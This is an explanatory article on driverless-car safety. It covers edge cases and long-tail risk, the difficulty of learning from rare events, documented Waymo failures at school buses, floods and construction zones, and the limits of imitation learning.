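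Chinese companies such as Baidu also run robotaxis, but the American reporting order doesn't cover their driving in China, so neither Waymo's method nor IIHS's can measure how safe those fleets are from American records. A fair comparison would need their mileage, their crashes and a human benchmark for the same Chinese streets.

Any of these companies can drive the required distance without great difficulty. A fleet that was four times safer than human drivers could probably show a lower rate of injury crashes within about 2 million miles, which Waymo's cars now cover in half a week.

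## What are edge cases, and why do they limit safety?

An *edge case* is a situation so rare that a driverless car's designers did not plan for it or the car's training data barely includes it. Russell argues that edge cases are the main obstacle to making driverless cars ten times safer than human drivers. Whether he is right depends largely on how many different edge cases there are and how much of the danger of driving comes from them.

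### Edge cases, corner cases and the long tail

Engineers have not settled on one definition of an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) uses one adapted from Koopman's: a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention before a car can handle it safely. "Rare" is relative to the size of the fleet. A situation that comes up once in 100 million miles hardly matters to one driver, but Americans drive 3.29 trillion miles a year, so a fleet that did all of that driving would meet it about 33,000 times a year. "Novel" covers new things that may soon become common, such as electric scooters when they first appeared.

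Some engineers also distinguish edge cases from *corner cases*. As Rahmani and colleagues describe it, an edge case takes one condition to an extreme, such as very poor visibility. A corner case combines several conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a sudden need to brake. Many papers use the two terms as synonyms, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021).

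A situation may be rare on the road or only in the training data, and the difference matters. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines a corner case relative to the data engineers have already collected, so a situation stops being a corner case once they add examples of it. Koopman takes a similar view in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where even an everyday sight can be an edge case. His team tested a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

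Koopman goes further, arguing that unless the equipment is faulty, any mistake by a driverless car means it has met an edge case. That makes his claim that safety is "won or lost" on edge cases true by definition. To test whether rare situations limit safety, researchers need to identify them by something other than whether the car failed, such as how often they occur on the road.

The *long tail* is the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman also calls it a heavy tail and compares it to a lottery. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably never see the grand prize, which has odds of one in 292 million, even though it matters most to players.

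Researchers also apply the term to much more common situations. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recorded stretches of driving, covers "long-tail" situations that occur less than 0.03 percent of the time. If that means fewer than 0.03 percent of ten-second stretches, such a situation could come up as often as once every nine hours of driving, or about every 185 miles at 20 miles per hour. A hazard that arises once in a million miles is over 5,000 times rarer, so good results on this dataset may be weak evidence that a car can handle it.

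### Rare objects, rare combinations and rare demands

A situation can be rare because it contains a rare object. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. But a car can often deal with an unfamiliar object without knowing what it is. For example, it can avoid driving into a sofa without recognising it.

Rare combinations of ordinary things are harder to list. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian at a crossing rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross and then go. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the correct action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. There are also many possible combinations. A list of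 100 ordinary street features yields 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, although most of them make no difference to how a car should drive.

A scene can also require the car to do something it rarely has to do, even when nothing in the scene is strange. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. The ball is harmless, but a child may be running after it, so the car should slow down for someone its sensors can't yet detect.

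Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something seemed odd, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see and would have caught if he had driven between them. He only had to notice that something was wrong and give himself time to work it out, which didn't require having met this situation before.

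An unusual situation matters to safety only if it changes what the car should do. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, used a similar rule to select 20,000 20-second driving clips. An unusual object, road condition or event counted only if it led to a meaningful change in the car's behaviour, such as braking, yielding or changing lanes. By this rule, a sofa would count if it were in the lane but not on the pavement. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) had already proposed that a corner case must involve a relevant object in a relevant place.

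To apply the rule, Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model rate the difficulty of more than 100,000 candidate clips from 1 to 10. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted 82 percent. In the finished dataset, 81 percent of clips scored 5 or 6, meaning the car had to adjust but was not close to a collision. Only 0.4 percent, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10, the range for extremely rare and dangerous situations. Even a large dataset built to capture rare situations therefore contains few of the most dangerous ones.

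The rule could discard some situations that the car failed to recognise, because the clips show what the car did, not what it should have done. If a car drove past a hazard without reacting, its behaviour would not change and the clip would get a low score.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Suppose two fleets each meet a hazard they can't handle once every 100,000 miles. For Fleet A, these are ten hazards that each come up once per million miles. For Fleet B, they are 10,000 hazards that each come up once per billion miles. If the hazards are equally harmful, the two fleets are equally dangerous.

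Engineers now drive each fleet for 10 million test miles and permanently fix every hazard it meets. Each fleet has about 100 encounters. The chance of never meeting a particular hazard follows the same Poisson formula as the chance of having no crashes. Each of Fleet A's hazards comes up ten times on average over that distance, so the chance of missing it is e^(−10), or one in 22,000, and the engineers have almost certainly found all ten. Each of Fleet B's hazards comes up 0.01 times on average, so the chance of missing it is e^(−0.01), or 99 percent, and the engineers have found only about 100 of the 10,000. Fleet A is now almost free of these hazards, while Fleet B still meets one every 101,000 miles.

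Real hazards presumably vary in frequency. In the table, Fleet C's risk comes in equal parts from hazards that arise once per 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion miles.

| Test miles | Risk left, Fleet A | Risk left, Fleet B | Risk left, Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 million | under 0.01% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 million | almost none | 90% | 45% |
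| 1 billion | almost none | 37% | 25% |
| 10 billion | almost none | under 0.01% | 7% |

Fleet C's engineers make quick progress at first, but the fleet then has to drive ten times as far to remove each further fifth of the original risk. Cutting the risk to a tenth of its original level takes about 7 billion miles. That would take more than 30 years at 4 million miles a week, roughly what Waymo drives now.

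Koopman made this argument with larger numbers at a NASA workshop, in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He imagined two cars that each met an unsafe surprise every million miles and had 1 billion miles of testing. The first car could meet 100 kinds of surprise, so testing would reveal each kind about ten times. The second could meet 100,000 kinds, so testing would reveal only 1 percent of them, and fixing those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the cars and fixing each failure.

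Nobody knows whether real hazards are distributed more like Fleet A's or Fleet B's. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. He has since become more confident that the tail is a serious problem, and writes that catching enough edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible.

The arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes exactly one hazard. A car that learns to slow down for any unidentified object in its lane has dealt with sofas, ladders and mattresses. If each of Fleet B's fixes also covered 99 similar hazards, 10 million test miles would remove 63 percent of its risk instead of 1 percent. Koopman agrees that generalising from known cases helps, and he wants cars to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously. He also warns that retraining a car on a known problem doesn't always fix it, in which case even Fleet A's engineers would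 make slower progress than the table shows.

### Learning from rare events

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) offers an explanation of why such training is difficult. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. At each step, the training software calculates an adjustment from each example in a batch and applies the average, called the gradient. If dangerous situations make up only a tiny share of the examples, random variation in the ordinary ones can obscure the dangerous ones' effect on that average.

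Liu and Feng assume that the adjustments called for by ordinary examples average out to zero, because ordinary driving teaches the network little about avoiding crashes. The training software could therefore set those adjustments to zero and still get the right answer on average. If the squared adjustments are the same size on average for ordinary and safety-critical examples, leaving the ordinary ones in makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/*ρ* times as large, where *ρ* is the share of examples that are safety-critical.

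Suppose one example in a million is critical and always calls for an adjustment of +1, while every ordinary example calls for +1 or −1 at random. The true average adjustment is then one-millionth. If all the examples are included, random variation in the average of *n* examples is about 1/√*n*, so the network needs a trillion examples before the variation is as small as the true average. If the software sets the ordinary adjustments to zero, the network needs only about a million examples, because that many would typically include one critical example.

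A share of one in a million is realistic. At 20 miles per hour, Fleet A's 10 million test miles take 1.8 billion seconds. If each of its 100 encounters lasts ten seconds, hazards appear in one second out of every 1.8 million. The engineers have seen all ten hazards, but a network trained on the raw recordings might still learn little about them. This is why Liu and Feng say the shape of the tail is not essential. Koopman's argument requires a very large number of different hazards, but theirs applies even to a single hazard if it is rare enough. The problem also gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

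The calculation describes an extreme case. Its assumption about the size of *Y*² is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. Once the network drives well in ordinary traffic, examples of such traffic probably lead to smaller adjustments and so add less noise.

Engineers can also give rare events more weight, but first they must decide which events count. In an earlier draft, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng explain that crashes alone may not be enough, because the network must also learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. The part of a crash recording from before the danger began may also be useless. According to the 2024 paper, existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, while the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to one.

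Liu and Feng gave rarity as a main reason driverless cars were still much less safe than people. Waymo's record now shows that a fleet can be several times safer than human drivers in its operating domain despite that problem. Rarity may still explain why further improvement is difficult, or why a car has trouble outside familiar conditions.

### How much of the risk is in the tail?

A driverless car that never learns to handle rare situations well may still be much safer than human drivers, because it can avoid their ordinary mistakes. Suppose that out of every 100 human crashes, 90 come from ordinary lapses, such as drunk driving or inattention, and 10 come from rare situations. A car that prevents 95 percent of the ordinary crashes but has twice as many in rare situations would have 4.5 + 20 = 24.5 crashes over the same distance. It would be about four times safer than human drivers, although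 82 percent of its crashes would happen in rare situations.

To be ten times safer, a driverless car can have only 10 crashes. Ordinary lapses account for 4.5 of these, which leaves 5.5 for odd situations, compared with 10 for human drivers. The car must therefore handle odd situations almost twice as well as people do. Even if it never had an ordinary crash, it would have to do at least as well as people in those situations.

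These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the machine still prevents 95 percent of ordinary crashes but has *m* times as many crashes in odd situations as people do, its overall crash rate is 0.05(1 − *q*) + *qm* times the human rate, where *q* is the share of human crashes that come from odd situations. The table shows how well the machine must handle odd situations to reach two levels of safety.

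| Share of human crashes from odd situations | Crashes allowed in odd situations, to be 4 times safer overall | To be 10 times safer overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 times as many as people | 5 times as many |
| 5% | 4 times as many | about the same |
| 10% | twice as many | 45% fewer |
| 20% | about the same | 70% fewer |
| 30% | 28% fewer | 78% fewer |

Russell's claim is therefore strongest if the public demands that driverless cars be ten times safer than human drivers and odd situations cause more than about 5 percent of human crashes. If a car only has to be four times safer, it can be worse than people in odd situations and still meet that target, unless those situations cause about 20 percent or more of human crashes.

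Crash records don't give the true share of crashes that happen in odd situations, because a crash that isn't put down to drink, speed or inattention may have happened in an ordinary one. Human crashes also leave out situations that people handle easily but a machine may not. Few drivers crash because they misunderstand a worker's hand-held stop sign, so such crashes would barely appear among the example's 10 crashes in odd situations. Any crashes the machine had there would also have to fit within its allowance of 5.5.

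The machine in the example could also break Koopman's rule against shifting risk, because it is twice as dangerous as human drivers in odd situations, and many of those might involve road workers or children.

Where Waymo now operates, most of the remaining injury risk seems to come from ordinary mistakes by other drivers, so its crashes so far don't resemble those of the invented machine. Waymo has had three serious crashes there in 271.3 million miles, so its true rate of serious crashes from all causes, including rare situations, is unlikely to be higher than one every 31 million miles. The rate for human drivers is about one every 5 million miles.

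That limit does not apply to snow, freeways or cities with different hazards. It also doesn't measure how often the cars fail without seriously hurting anyone. Suppose Waymo's cars met a situation they couldn't handle once every million miles, and one in 100 of those failures caused a serious crash. Over the same distance, they would have failed 271 times, but those failures would have caused fewer than three serious crashes. Incidents in which nobody was hurt can therefore provide far more information about rare situations than the number of serious crashes.

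## How have driverless cars failed in unusual situations?

Since 2025, driverless cars have passed stopped school buses, driven into a flood, entered closed freeway lanes and hit a child near a school. Most of these failures hurt nobody, so they barely show up in crash statistics. Few of the situations were rare, and in several the car detected the hazard but still did the wrong thing.

All of these cars belonged to Waymo, which doesn't mean that other companies' cars do better.

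### School buses and a conflict between two rules

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop sign out on the left and a crossing arm extended at the front. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered right to clear the front of the bus, turned left across it and drove past the bus's left side. On the way, it passed close to the children. A competent driver would have waited until the lights stopped flashing.

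Waymo said a school bus was blocking the driveway one of its cars was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If that is right, the car failed partly because it could not see the signals. But a careful driver who saw children getting off a school bus would stop even without seeing the sign.

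Waymo gave a different cause for the wider problem in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. Both rules make sense separately, but the software wrongly put clearing the path ahead of staying stopped for the school bus.

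The feature was not new, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced the problem by changing how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes wrongly classified a stopped car as blocking a bus. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, giving thousands of cars the same fault. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident.

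The August release probably doesn't explain every violation, because Atlanta's schools have recorded violations since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. It linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions. But on 20 November, Austin's school district told Waymo it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say it had updated its software. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. In one case, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

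The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks which criteria should make a company stand down when there is proof that its cars are breaking the law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

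#### Did the fix work?

Austin's count suggests that the fix helped. The district's total had reached 23 violations by 23 January 2026, an increase of four in about six school weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, it would have expected nine more, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about 1 in 18. Waymo also claimed a "material improvement", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

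But the violations continued. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

That could be true even if the fix cut the rate sharply, because the fault had been widespread for about two months before the fix, whereas NHTSA's query came almost a year after it. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled over that time. Still, the later incidents show that the fix was incomplete or that other faults have the same result. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but police don't necessarily cite every violation.

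Waymo also claims to be safer around school buses than human drivers, but that is a low standard. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that drivers illegally pass school buses about 42 million times a year. Americans drive 3.29 trillion miles a year, so that is about 13 illegal passes per million miles. Dividing Waymo's 1.5 violations a week in Austin by the roughly 2 million miles a week that its whole fleet was driving in October 2025 gives less than one per million miles.

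That comparison understates Waymo's violation rate because it divides one city's violations by the miles driven in every city. If a tenth of the driving was in Austin, the rate there was 7.5 per million miles, which is much closer to the human figure. The share of encounters with stopped buses in which the cars failed would be better evidence. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered.

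### When the remote assistant is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and requested help from a human, who gave it the wrong answer. The car then passed the bus while students were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, used video to reconstruct the incident in its report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

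On a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on an undivided road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth vehicle passed while it waited. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the vehicle behind it.

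Until the agent answered, the car had behaved better than the drivers around it. It had detected what might be a loading school bus, and it had stopped and waited while that was uncertain. The failure came from the agent and from a design that let one answer override the evidence from the car's own sensors. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No".

Even if agents are reliable, one answer may not be enough when the car had good reason to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software is 90 percent sure that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly one time in 50. Before the agent answers, the odds that the signals are active are 9 to 1. A "No" is 49 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are on, so it cuts the odds to 9 to 49. That leaves about a 16 percent chance that the signals are active.

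If the agent wrongly says that the signals are on, the car loses a minute, but if the agent wrongly says that they are off, the car may drive into a child. A safer design would therefore accept one "Yes" but require a second opinion, or a clear view of the folded stop arm, before the car acts on a "No".

Six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistance played in deciding whether a car could pass a stopped school bus. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote operators, according to School Bus Fleet.

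Remote assistance also works only if the car has time to wait for an answer. A car stopped behind a bus can wait ten seconds, but a car going 65 miles per hour travels more than 950 feet in that time. On a freeway, the software has to choose a safe action before anyone can reply.

### Detecting a hazard without responding properly

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports.

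A competent driver who could not judge the depth would have stopped short of the water or turned around. Slowing down is a sensible response to many hazards, such as spray or an unfamiliar object at the roadside, but it doesn't help much if the water is deep enough to carry the car away. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, but did not explain why the software behaved that way. Stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end crash, so this may have been another case of two reasonable aims in conflict.

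The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, and changed the cars' maps. These changes keep the cars away from flooded roads but don't make them any better at handling them, and they work only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. Three weeks later, the company was still working on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

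Roadworks caused a longer series of failures, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone on a freeway, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo limited its freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was under way.

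Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard. The second explanation would be a conflict of priorities like the one with school buses. In either case, a competent driver would have noticed the cones and stayed out, or at least slowed down on realising the mistake.

The sequence also shows how narrow a fix can be. After Phoenix, Waymo worked on freeway closures, but a month later its cars failed to respect a closed lane. The June remedy was broader, and the cars now slow down whenever they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This could protect workers even if the software misreads the layout. Waymo also improved how the cars recognise these zones and respond to emergency vehicles in them, and it gave remote assistants more ability to help.

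Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June, but California imposed a freeway ban in November, again partly because cars had entered a construction zone. If those incidents happened after June, as the timing of the ban suggests, even the broader remedy was insufficient.

Perception may have mattered more in some earlier recalls. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo attributed collisions with chains and gates to how its cars either detected or responded to them. Waymo has also recalled software that could mispredict how a towed vehicle would move, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

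### A child outside a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the large SUV ahead of it, into the Waymo's path.

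The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour in a 25 mile-per-hour zone. It braked, hit her with the front right of the car and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Waymo said that its car braked to under 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The estimate for the human driver comes from Waymo's own peer-reviewed model. If that estimate is right, the car's quick reaction made a large difference, because an impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

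The comparison begins when the child appears, and it presumably starts the human driver at the same speed as the car. But a careful human might have been driving more slowly. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was appropriately cautious, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

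A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to its braking distance. The Waymo slowed from 17 to about 6 miles per hour, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. Waymo's modelled human driver slowed from 17 to 14 miles per hour, a fall of 17² − 14² = 93 in the square of the speed. The table applies the same reductions to other approach speeds.

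| Approach speed | Speed at contact, Waymo's braking | Speed at contact, modelled human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19 mph | 23 mph |
| 17 mph (actual) | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
| 11 mph | stops in time | 5 mph |

The calculation doesn't account for the shorter distance a slower car covers before its brakes take effect, so it probably understates the benefit of slowing down. Even so, at 15 miles per hour the Waymo would have stopped before reaching her. That was the speed limit in another part of the school zone, which ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. A human with ordinary reactions who had slowed to 11 miles per hour would have hit her no harder than the Waymo did.

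The car reacted faster than a person could, and it was driving well below the limit. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that many human drivers speed in school zones and would have hit her harder. But a driver who expected children to come out from between the cars could have avoided the collision even with slower reactions. The NTSB did not give a cause for the collision in its preliminary report of March 2026.

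### When to move and when to stay still

A driverless car can also fail after a collision, when someone may be touching it or lying under it. In 2023, for example, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Blad recounts that California suspended Cruise's permits that year after deciding that the company's cars could not operate safely without a human driver.

In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency workers lifted the right side of the car. KQED reports that the boy went to the hospital with moderate injuries. Waymo said he had opened the door while the car was traveling at 35 miles per hour and tried to get out before it stopped.

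A rule to stay still after contact would have helped the pedestrian in San Francisco, but it would have kept the car on the boy's foot. The right action depends on where the person is and which way the wheels will move. A driver in the Waymo would have heard the boy screaming and could have asked someone outside whether to move.

### Many cars failing together

During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars blocked streets, and the company temporarily suspended its service, according to KQED. Human drivers are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, and those who get it wrong don't all make the same mistake.

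One stopped driverless car is a nuisance, but dozens stopped at once can block the streets that fire engines need. An event that stops cars across a whole city is therefore more dangerous than the same number of stoppages spread over a year.

An emergency that affects many driverless cars at once can overwhelm remote assistance. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars in a city each ask for help once every four hours, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, about two agents would be busy at any moment. If the traffic lights failed and every car asked for help every two minutes, an average of 250 agents would be busy. A company that staffs for ordinary days will run short of agents in such an emergency.

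The freeway failures came in clusters too. Five of the six known cases in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. If those 13 cases had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days, the chance of seven on any given day would have been less than one in ten million. More likely, several cars running the same software met the same closure or similar ones. A company that monitors its cars live could in principle warn the rest of the fleet after the first car's mistake.

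### Which of these situations were rare?

Hardly any of the situations were edge cases in the sense of something that the designers could not have planned for.

| Situation | Main fault | How rare is the situation? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Conflict between two rules, after a change in prediction | Thousands of encounters a week |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from remote assistance | As above |
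| Closed freeway ramps and lanes | Perception, wrong priorities or both | Common, and usually planned in advance |
| Flooded road | Detected the water but did not stop | Uncommon, but often forecast |
| Child running out near a school | Perhaps too little anticipation | Expected at drop-off time |
| City-wide power cut | Many cars stuck at once | Rare, but foreseeable |
| Person under or against the car | Did not respond to where the person was | Very rare |

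Even the flood was foreseeable, since two flash-flood warnings were in force in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Every learner driver has to know about lowered railway crossing arms, yet Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* uses the term "edge-case" for cars that drove past them.

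The record probably overstates the share of failures that happen in common situations. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and a mistake that many cars repeat is more likely to lead to a recall. If a car misreads a strange scene once without hitting anything, the public may never learn of it. The documented cases therefore show that familiar situations cause more trouble than Russell's argument would suggest, but they don't show that strange situations cause little.

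A common situation can also produce a rare failure. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week in the autumn came to about one in every 2,000 encounters. The failures depended on details such as where the car was standing and whether the software calculated that the car was in the way. More recordings of human drivers at school buses would not have exposed the fault in the August release, because it arose from how two parts of Waymo's software worked together.

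## Why may a car trained to imitate drivers fail in a new situation?

Imitation learning trains a driving system to do what human drivers did in recorded situations. It works well in ordinary traffic and saves engineers from writing a rule for everything a driver might do. It can fail in a new situation because small errors have put the car in a position the recorded drivers were never in, or because the system learned to rely on a misleading clue. Other causes are that good drivers seldom show how to escape from danger, and that the recordings don't include the drivers' reasons for their actions.

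### How behaviour cloning works

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record people driving and split the recordings into examples, each pairing a situation with what the driver did next. A neural network predicts the driver's action in each example, and the *loss* measures how far the prediction is from the recorded action. The training software adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over many examples.

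The idea of training a car to imitate drivers goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that learned in the late 1980s to follow a road from camera and laser data. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from Waymo, describes a much larger version. Its network receives a drawing of the scene from above, 80 metres square, showing the lanes, traffic lights, planned route and other road users. It also receives the car's path over the previous eight seconds. It then predicts the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a separate controller works out how to steer and brake to reach them.

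Other networks choose from a list of actions. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, also from Waymo, gave their cloned driver 217 combinations of steering and acceleration. If *s* is a recorded situation, *a* is the human's action and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gives to that action, the loss is the average of −ln π(*a*|*s*) over all *n* examples:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln π(*aᵢ*|*sᵢ*)

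An average like this can hide very bad performance in rare situations. Suppose one example in a million is dangerous, and the network gives the human's action a probability of 99 percent in ordinary examples but only 1 percent in dangerous ones. The average loss is then about 0.01, and the dangerous examples contribute less than 0.000005 of it. Raising the probability in ordinary examples from 99 to 99.001 percent would reduce the loss by twice as much as getting every dangerous example right.

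Engineers can partly correct this by choosing which examples the car learns from. Lu and colleagues cut over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second runs. A separate model rated how likely each run was to end in a collision or near miss if planning software drove it again in a simulator. They then had their own systems drive the test runs in simulation and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road.

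A model trained to imitate drivers failed in 9.7 percent of the hardest 1 percent of test runs when it learned from all the data, and in 5.8 percent when it learned only from the hardest tenth. When it learned only from the hardest 1 percent of the data, it failed in 7.7 percent of the same test runs and did worse in ordinary driving too, presumably because it had too few examples to learn from.

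### Small errors add up

A car trained to imitate drivers learns from recordings of human driving. When the car drives itself, its own actions determine where it goes next, so a small mistake can put it in a position that none of the recordings show. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the positions it learned from. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it encounters in use.

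*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier, on how much worse a cloned driver can do than the expert it imitates. If the cloned driver makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step in situations the expert would be in, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then over *T* steps its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *εT²*. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the extra penalty would be only about *εT*.

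Suppose a car chooses an action five times a second and makes one mistake in 100,000 steps. A ten-minute trip has 3,000 steps, so about 3 percent of trips include a mistake. If the car never recovers from its first mistake, those trips go wrong halfway through on average, with 1,500 steps left. That makes an average of 45 wrong steps per trip (0.03 × 1,500), compared with 0.03 if the car recovers from each mistake immediately.

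| Length of trip | Average wrong steps, if the car recovers at once | If it never recovers | Theoretical limit, *εT*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.003 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 10 minutes | 0.03 | 45 | 90 |
| 20 minutes | 0.06 | 176 | 360 |

The limit describes the worst case, which some problems reach. Most mistakes in real driving are easier to recover from. For example, a car that drifts ten centimetres from the centre of its lane is still in a familiar situation.

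Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". The system first learns from the expert's driving. Then it drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The engineers add these answers to the data, retrain the system and repeat. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows in proportion to *uεT*, where *u* is the most a single wrong action could cost if the expert then took over. If the expert could always recover within about five steps, the ten-minute trip would have an extra cost of around 0.15 at the same error rate.

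The researchers tested DAgger in a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. Recording more laps by a human player didn't reduce the cloned driver's falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to one.

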